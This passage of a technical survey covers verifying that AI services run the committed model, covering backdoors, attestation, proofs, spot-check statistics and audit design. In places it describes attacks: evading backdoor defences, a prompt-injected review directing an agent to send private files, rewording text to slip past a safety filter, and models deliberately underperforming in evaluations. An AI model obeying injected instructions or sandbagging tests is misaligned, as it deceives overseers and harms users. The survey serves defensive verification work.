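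Some defences work without finding the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues propose adding random noise to the input several times and averaging the answers, which cancels the effect of small malicious changes. But a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that needs larger changes. Further training may not help, because the signature-based backdoor can survive it. The insurer could also compare the model's labels with those from an unrelated developer's model, which is unlikely to respond to the same key. The two models may still share ordinary mistakes.

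### False documents and tool results

If a claimant submits a forged repair estimate for $9,000, the model processes it like any other. The request hash matches and the proof is valid, because the model did process that document and output "pay", but neither shows that the car needs repairs.

AI agents are more exposed because most of the text they read comes from outside, such as web pages, emails and the results of other programs. The paper on KNOX, a monitored sandbox built by Duddu and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to fetch product reviews, summarise them and email the summary to someone. An attacker who can edit one review could insert an instruction to send private files to a different address. This is called prompt injection. If the model follows the instruction, a proof of inference will still verify the output.

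KNOX would block that email because it does not fit the plan made from the user's request. But an attacker could post a false review praising a dangerous product. The agent would fetch, summarise and send as planned, so the monitor would not intervene. KNOX also uses a language model to judge whether actions comply with privacy law, and that model can make mistakes.

Cryptography can help establish where an input came from. The TLSNotary protocol lets a user prove to a third party that some text came from a particular website's server. An insurer's agent could use it to prove that it took the price of a bumper from the manufacturer's site. The price could still be wrong. The agent can also choose which parts of the page to reveal, so the proof might include the price but leave out a note that the bumper is for another car. *Secure Tool Manifest and Digital Signing Solution* (Jamshidi, Nafi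 and colleagues, 2026) proposes signed tool requests for agents, but these also cannot show that a tool's answer is true.

### Who vouches for a model commitment?

A commitment does not contain the model's name, so somebody has to say which model it stands for. With ordinary software, outsiders can check this themselves if the builds are reproducible. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that a single person can expose a substitution by publishing a mismatch.

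Outsiders can't check a closed model this way, because they have neither its weights nor the means to repeat its training. In *PAL*M*, verifiers therefore get their reference values from a trusted authority. If that authority is the developer, the insurer can catch a host or reseller that substitutes another model, but it can't catch the developer doing the same.

Suppose a developer publishes a commitment for "Model 4" in March, and an outside laboratory tests that model. In June, the developer releases weights that cost less to run under the same name, with a new commitment. Every later proof is valid for the June weights, which nobody outside the company has tested. An insurer would notice the change only if it compared the new commitment with the one in the laboratory's report.

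An evaluator's statement that "the model with this hash passed these tests" is also more useful to the insurer than "this is Model 4", because it gives the insurer a reason to use the model other than the developer's reputation.

Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a trainer could also use a backdoor honestly, by revealing the planted secret to prove that it trained the model. Anyone could check the claim by running the model on two inputs. This would show who trained the model, but not whether the model is any good, and it works only for the restricted networks in their proof.

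### Prompts, filters and routing

A provider's service usually includes more than the committed model. Some proof designs also let the provider commit to a hidden system prompt. The proofs then show that the prompt has not changed, but they don't reveal its contents. If the prompt has contained "approve when in doubt" from the start, the insurer will receive valid proofs for years without learning of the instruction.

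Routing creates a similar problem. A provider might use a large model for difficult claims and a small one for the rest, and publish a commitment to each model. Every label then has a valid proof that one of the two models produced it. Unless the provider has also committed to the routing rule, the insurer cannot tell whether a $20,000 claim went to the small model because it was simple or because the large one was busy.

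If a safety filter replaces the model's reply with a standard refusal, the refusal has no valid proof, because the model did not write it. If the client agreed to accept refusals without proof, the provider could withhold any answer it disliked and blame the filter. To prevent this, the commitment or attestation has to cover the whole service, including the filter. The Azure attestation policy that Bicakci describes partly meets this requirement.

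### Linking a safety test to the model in service

Help Net Security notes that an outside safety evaluator normally cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one customers get. Verification can solve this problem, because if both models have the same commitment, the test results apply to the model in service.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed publishing benchmark scores with zero-knowledge proofs, so that clients need not take a developer's word for them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use TEEs instead, and link the score to each reply:

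1. An auditor and a regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions. The auditor sends these to a TEE in encrypted form, and the developer sends the encrypted weights, so neither sees the other's material.
2. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the test program or the model from tampering with the result. It then attests to the hashes of the model, program and questions, together with the score, and publishes this record in a transparency log.
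3. When the model goes into service, another TEE fetches the record, hashes the weights it receives and stops if they do not match.
4. For every request, that TEE signs the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the score together.

The insurer could then show a court that a label came from a model with a particular test score. If the label was clearly wrong, the same record could help show a regulator that the test was inadequate.

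Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama 3.1 8B and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave had no GPU and little memory, so they used four-bit weights. The table compares the prototype with an ordinary GPU server that ran the model at 16-bit precision.

| | Enclave, four-bit | GPU, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
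| Similarity of summaries to reference summaries (BERT score) | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside the enclave.

Newer hardware removes most of this overhead. PAL*M can attest to evaluations and chat sessions on an Intel server with an H100 and adds less than 11% to the time for common operations. Schnabl and colleagues also noted that protected GPUs could not yet work together on one model, but they can in the Blackwell systems that Asad and Grunseid describe.

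The design also lets a developer test a quantized copy of a model and serve the full model, with an attestation that the copy was made from it. This is risky, since the table shows a difference of 7.5 percentage points between the two versions on MMLU. A client should ask for a test of the exact version it will use.

In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported a test of a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, inside a TEE with an H100. The evaluators used secret prompts that no model had processed before, covering weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. The prompts were secret because a developer can train on test questions, deliberately or by accident. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of this in about half of 31 models.

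The evaluators still had to trust Google more than the design intends. They could not inspect all of the code that ran the model, because some of it was proprietary. Outsiders could not reproduce the operating system builds, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. The test also had no link to the copy of Gemini that customers use. Adding one would require attested serving, and Ansari found that Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer NVIDIA's confidential computing through their model services.

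### Proving that a safety filter ran

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) attest to a safety filter instead of a model. An agent's developer puts an open-source filter and a small control program in a TEE, which measures both. The developer then loads the private agent, whose messages must pass through the filter. For each reply, the TEE signs a hash of the request and reply together with the measurement. A user can then check that the named filter ran, but doesn't see the agent's instructions.

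In simulated attacks, verification detected every change to the filter's code, the attestation or the reply. The filter and the agent ran 25 to 38% slower in the TEE, and each attestation added a tenth of a second. The server cost 19 cents an hour instead of one cent, mainly because the TEE needed more memory.

The filter was much less reliable than the proof. In one test, Jin and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, as the filter, and it caught only 54% of unsafe content. At that rate, 46% of unsafe messages would get through, each with valid proof that the filter had checked it. A dishonest developer could get more through by trying different wording on the public filter until something passed. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the system as proof of safety.

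The prototype also called Llama Guard through an outside service, OpenRouter. The attestation shows that the program was written to send the text there and act on the result, but not which model OpenRouter ran. Running the filter inside the TEE would let the attestation cover the model too, though a model of that size would need more powerful hardware.

### When the test is poor

An attested score can be accurate but have little bearing on the risk that matters to the client. For example, a low rate of toxic replies does not show that a model can recognise insurance fraud. Small tests can also miss rare failures. A model that fails on one prompt in 200 has an 8% chance of passing all 500 prompts in a test. Schnabl and colleagues also mention models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. Attestation cannot prevent this, because the same weights can behave differently in a test and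 in service.

Keeping the questions secret protects a test from the developer but also prevents clients from judging the test's quality. Most clients will see only a hash and a score, so they have to rely on the auditor's reputation or on a regulator who has read the questions.

The insurer would learn more from a test on its own past claims, with labels that adjusters confirmed by inspecting the cars. It could run the test in a TEE to keep the claims private, using the exact model, system prompt and settings named in its contract. A good result would be strong evidence that the model handles ordinary claims well. The test probably wouldn't reveal a backdoor, because the past claims are unlikely to contain the trigger.

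## How much checking is enough, and what does it cost?

Some checks take almost no computation and can cover every reply. Stronger checks take much more, so an auditor usually runs them on a sample. A small random sample can expose a provider that cheats regularly, but it will probably miss a single altered reply, even if that reply is the most important one.

### The arithmetic of spot checks

If a share *f* of replies is bad and an auditor checks *n* random replies with a perfect test, the chance of finding at least one bad reply is

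1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 1% of replies are bad, an auditor who checks a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one bad reply. If a fraction *f* of replies are bad, the auditor needs about 3/*f* checks for the same chance, which means 29 if a tenth are bad and almost 3,000 if one in 1,000 is. The total number of replies hardly matters, so a sample of 300 works about as well for a billion replies as for 100,000.

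Real tests also miss some bad replies. If a test catches each bad reply with probability *d*, the auditor has to replace *f* with *fd*. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) considers a provider that cheats on 10% of requests and a test that catches only 1% of the bad replies. Then *fd* is 0.1%, and about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of detection. In the paper's experiments on four models, the test caught 1.3 to 10.3% of replies when the provider secretly switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, and 42 to 99% when it switched to a smaller model. Even a weak test can therefore expose regular cheating, as long as it almost never flags an honest reply.

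### False alarms

If a service sends a million replies a day, a test that wrongly flags 1% of honest replies will raise about 10,000 false alarms a day. If 100 of those million replies are bad and the test catches all of them, about 99% of its alarms are still false.

Spot checks have the same problem. With this test, 300 checks of a completely honest provider produce at least one flag 95% of the time, so one flag is weak evidence of cheating. The auditor has to count flags over a larger sample. In 3,000 checks, an honest provider should get about 30 flags, and one that cheats on 1% of replies should get about 60. If the auditor raises an alarm only above 45 flags, it wrongly accuses an honest provider about 0.4% of the time and catches the cheating one about 97% of the time.

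Guo and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which the auditor checks 3,000 replies a day and, if it flags four or more, rejects the provider. They put the false-positive rate below one in 100,000 replies, so an honest provider would fail on fewer than one day in ten million. A provider that cheats on 10% of requests would fail on at least 30% of days, so its chance of passing every day for a month is about one in 40,000.

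The false-positive rate is the weak point. The researchers tested only a few thousand honest replies and saw no false alarms, so they had to extrapolate the rate from the highest scores. If the real rate were one in 1,000, an honest provider would fail on about a third of days.

Retesting helps when the errors are independent. A second test with a 1% false-positive rate would cut 10,000 false alarms to 100, and a third would cut them to one. But if rounding on the auditor's type of GPU caused the first alarm, the same GPU will probably raise it again. The auditor should therefore repeat the test on the provider's type of hardware, or use a different method. False alarms can also repeat in tests that use only the output text. *API-TAIL* tolerates a false-alarm rate of up to 10% on any honest endpoint. A host with unusual but legitimate settings may fail several times in a row, so repeated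 failures are a good reason to investigate it but not to end its contract.

Repeated testing also raises the chance of a false alarm. An auditor who runs a daily test with a 1% chance of a false alarm has a 97% chance of at least one in a year. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a running score that the auditor can check after every reply while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a preset limit.

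### One altered reply

Karvonen and colleagues argue that an auditor doesn't need to check every reply, because a systematic fault will show up in a random sample. A random sample is unlikely to catch a fault that occurs only once. If an employee of the provider changes one label among the insurer's 100,000 claims, a random sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including it.

The insurer can improve its chances by checking valuable claims more often. For example, it could check each claim with a probability equal to its value divided by $20,000, so that it always checks a $20,000 claim and checks a $500 claim 2.5% of the time. With an average claim of $2,000, this takes about 10,000 checks a year. Someone who split a $20,000 fraud into 40 false claims of $500 would still face a 64% chance that the insurer checks at least one of them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes audits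 for closed models, similarly recommends that clients focus their checks on the parts of a computation that an attacker is most likely to alter.

Providers can also treat a few users differently. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses an example from Anthropic's release of Claude Fable in June 2026. According to the model's system card, the service would silently give worse answers if a classifier detected someone using Fable to develop frontier language models. After public criticism, Anthropic changed this and now visibly sends such requests to another model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic had disclosed the practice, but Forethought points out that a company could secretly do the same to one political party or even one person, and outsiders would find it very hard to notice.

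An auditor's random requests would rarely trigger such a rule. The people it affects are better placed to find it, so a verification scheme should let every client demand a check of the replies it receives.

### Choices for the operator

Checking a reply before using it prevents harm but causes delay. Checking first suits signatures and attestations, which take milliseconds, and decisions that can wait. The insurer can hold a repair payment overnight while an auditor re-runs the claim, but it has to send a tow truck at once and check later. When checks happen later, an auditor can return to old records with better tests. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that this makes cheating riskier, because the cheater has to anticipate tests that don't exist yet.

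The operator must also decide what happens when a check fails. If the insurer's software stops paying claims after any failure, anyone who can corrupt a signature can stop the payments. If the software keeps paying, anyone who can block the check can disable verification. Sending the affected claims to an adjuster avoids both problems, as long as there are few of them. Some failures will occur even with honest providers and very strong methods. Song aims for a system in which an honest provider fails to produce a proof at most about once in a million replies. That would still be about one failure a day for a service that sends a million replies daily.

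A failed check rarely shows what caused it. Cankaya notes that a mismatch may come from cheating, a flipped bit or an error in the verifier's software. The two sides should agree in advance on a series of steps for handling mismatches, such as a repeat on another machine, disclosure of the exact settings, a larger sample and finally suspension. Otherwise, the provider may dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, so that checking deters nobody, or the verifier may treat every malfunction as fraud, and the agreement will soon collapse. In Cankaya's design, however, a provider that cannot produce a record matching its earlier hash fails outright, because otherwise it could delete incriminating records.

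Records should be kept for at least as long as someone may ask for a check. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Google keeps such logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. The companies keep these logs to detect misuse, and some customers arrange for OpenAI to keep nothing. An insurer that may face a lawsuit in three years should therefore store its own requests, replies and receipts. The longer it stores them, the more claimants a data breach would expose, so it should delete each file once nobody can dispute the claim.

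To allow later checks, the provider may need to store more than the text. The method Guo and colleagues propose stores about a kilobyte per token even for the largest open models, so a service that generates 500 million tokens a day would add about 500 gigabytes of records daily. The provider can delete these records if nobody requests an audit by a deadline.

Finally, the provider must not be able to tell which replies the auditor will check. In the same proposal, the auditor sends requests that look like any other user's, and the provider returns a commitment to its internal scores with each reply. The auditor reveals itself and demands proof only after receiving the commitment. This fails if the auditor always uses the same account or asks questions from a public benchmark. Drawing the sample from real traffic after the provider has answered, as Token-DiFR allows, avoids both problems.

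### Comparing the methods

The costs below come from the systems in earlier sections and depend heavily on the model and hardware.

| Method | Added cost | Delay | Who the client must trust | Who sees weights or prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed receipt | One signature per reply | Almost none | The provider, for what it ran | Nobody new, though outsiders may guess short texts from their hashes |
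| Signed model files | Seconds to minutes per load | None per reply | The signer, and the provider that runs the check | Nobody new |
| Attestation | From about 1% to 40% of performance, depending on software | Milliseconds | The chip maker, and anyone with physical access | Nobody new; can hide prompts from the provider |
| Redundant copies | One full run per extra copy | Until the slowest copy finishes | The operator and the comparator | Whoever runs the copies |
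| Re-run against a reference implementation | One fast pass per checked reply | Usually after the reply | The auditor | The auditor sees both |
| Statistical test through the API | From under 16 cents to about a dollar per audit | After many replies | Whoever supplies the reference | Nobody new |
| Refereed delegation | About four times an ordinary run in Verde, for an 8-billion-parameter model | Until the time for challenges ends | At least one honest party, or most of a committee | Usually every party that runs the model sees both |
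| Full cryptographic proof | 72 to 94 times the GPU time in FlashProve | About a minute for one request of 1,024 tokens | The proof software and the source of the model commitment | The provider sees prompts; FlashProve hides weights, Sable gradually reveals them |

Sampling reduces the computing needed for the most demanding methods. If one proof takes 80 times as much computing as a reply, 300 proofs take as much as 24,000 replies. That would add 24% to the computing for the insurer's 100,000 yearly claims, but less than 0.01% to a year's computing for a provider that answers a million requests a day. The increase is proportionally much smaller for a large service because the number of checks depends on the share of cheating the auditor wants to detect.

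Guo and colleagues' check takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original inference, but they expect to apply it to fewer than one request in 100,000. For all other requests, the provider only has to record some scores, which reduced throughput by 1% or less.

### The insurer

Re-running the model is unusually cheap for the insurer because the model is open-weight and the insurer needs only one word per claim. At one cent per claim, a second run of all 100,000 claims costs about $1,000 a year in computing. That is far less than one false $20,000 payment, so the insurer has no reason to check only a sample.

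The insurer should set the temperature to zero, since it gains nothing from random labels, and require a signed receipt for every reply. Each night, an auditor re-runs the day's claims on a different type of GPU, which makes a shared compiler fault less likely, and the insurer pays only after the labels match. The formula from Cooper and colleagues suggests that rounding will change about three labels per thousand, or some 300 a year. An adjuster can easily review these six or so claims a week, which also stops a dishonest provider from choosing the label in near-tied claims.

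Once a month, the auditor should also pool the scores from all the claims to look for quantization, which might change few labels. Adjusters should still inspect some of the cars.

### A car's camera system

A car has to detect a bad result before acting on it, so it can't wait for an outside auditor. The manufacturer controls the model and the computer, so the main danger is a fault rather than a dishonest provider. The car should verify the signatures on its software and model when it starts, then continuously compare the outputs of redundant copies while driving. The copies should run on different chips and, if possible, use different sensors.

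False alarms determine much of the design. At 30 frames a second, the car makes 108,000 comparisons an hour. If honest copies disagree on 1% of frames, a car that braked at every disagreement would brake about every three seconds, which is itself dangerous.

The car could instead wait for three disagreements in a row, which takes a tenth of a second. At 100 km/h, it would travel almost three metres in that time. If the disagreements were independent, false alarms would fall to about one every nine hours of driving. But glare or a dirty lens can affect many successive frames, so engineers have to measure the false-alarm rate on real roads.

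If the copies keep disagreeing about an obstacle, the car should assume that it is there and slow down. If one copy keeps giving odd results, the car should stop using it and pull over somewhere safe. The car should also save the few seconds of video around each disagreement, so that engineers can look across the whole fleet for a defective batch of chips or a type of scene that the model handles badly. Cryptographic proofs are far too slow here, and spot checks would leave most frames unchecked.

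### A regulator and a closed model

A regulator may want to know whether the closed model that answers the public is the one that an outside laboratory tested. It doesn't have the weights, and the provider won't hand them over. A workable scheme would have these steps:

1. The laboratory signs its test results together with a commitment to the whole service, including the system prompt, filters and routing rules.
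2. The provider signs a receipt for every reply, with a hash of the internal scores that it would need for a later check.
3. The regulator's staff send requests from ordinary accounts. Clients can also submit receipts for replies that they find suspicious.
4. After receiving the replies, the regulator selects some at random, and the provider has to prove that the committed model produced them.
5. The provider keeps the records until the deadline for challenges has passed. A missing record counts as a failure, and any other mismatch leads to the agreed investigation.

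For the fourth step, attestation is the most practical method today, but Song points out that it doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, and large providers use both. The prototype by Guo and colleagues suggests a way around this. The provider can serve requests on any chips, and only the sampled replies go to a protected machine, which recomputes them at full precision and measures how far the recorded scores differ. The prototype uses Intel's TDX, so the regulator still has to trust the hardware, but putting a few such machines under joint guard is far easier than doing so for a whole data centre.

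Providers have their own reasons to accept such a scheme. For example, *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions that verifiable inference would help developers detect tampering by insiders. The scheme would not detect a rule that targets only a few users unless one of them submitted a receipt, so users' right to submit receipts matters as much as the regulator's own sample.

### Ansari's ratings and state-level deployers

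Ansari's *Beyond Training*, from September 2026, rates how ready such methods are. It covers 20 mechanisms for governing AI at the point of use, including verification, filters and access limits.

| Readiness | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 15 | Token accounting, signed tool calls, output filters, rate limits |
| Near-term, about two to three years | 2 | Attested inference |
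| Requires research, about five to ten years | 2 | Zero-knowledge proofs, a hardware-backed certificate for each output |
| Speculative | 1 | Monitoring of energy and cost per inference |

A mechanism counts as "currently deployable" if a major provider already sells or uses the underlying technology, whether or not it works against someone who is trying to defeat it. Ansari therefore rated each mechanism again against 12 kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles: developer, deployer, user, and someone who fine-tunes the model. Against a user with few resources, 13 of the 20 mechanisms are adequate. Against a state that deploys the model itself, 17 are inadequate and the other three (attestation, signed tool calls and rate limits) offer partial protection.

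The main reason is that most of the mechanisms depend on a cooperative platform. A state with its own servers can switch off filters, falsify usage records and ignore licences. Attestation and signatures are harder to forge, but a state might steal or compromise the keys.

Ansari assigned the readiness ratings alone, mainly from vendor documents dated May 2026, which Ansari searched by keyword and did not read in full. When in doubt, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. An engineer from outside the field then independently rated seven mechanisms chosen at random. The two agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 when small differences counted less than large ones and 0.53 when all differences counted equally. With only seven mechanisms, one changed rating would move the 0.74 figure by about 0.13.

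Nobody else checked Ansari's ratings of protection against adversaries, so the finding about states is one person's judgement. The main argument for it is still convincing, because a rule that the deployer enforces cannot restrain a deployer who wants to break it. The rating for signed tool calls looks too generous, because it relies on the reasoning signatures from Anthropic and Google. Only the provider can check these signatures, so they do not protect an outsider against the provider. The rating for zero-knowledge proofs may be too harsh in the long run. Ansari rated them inadequate against states because no vendor offers them, and the paper appeared before FlashProve. No known mathematical weakness would let a state forge a proof.

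Even with proofs, a state could still run other models in secret. Cankaya proposes a system, meant for agreements between rival states, that tries to prevent this too. Simple devices on the network cables of a data centre hash all the traffic that enters and leaves its AI servers. The other state receives only the hashes and can later challenge a random selection. The matching records then go into a sealed room inside the data centre, where each state re-runs the work on its own computer. No result leaves the room unless the computers agree.

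Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The equipment would also need guards, inspections and protection against signals leaking from the building. The design is a working draft and does not specify how two hostile governments would decide whether a failed check was an accident.
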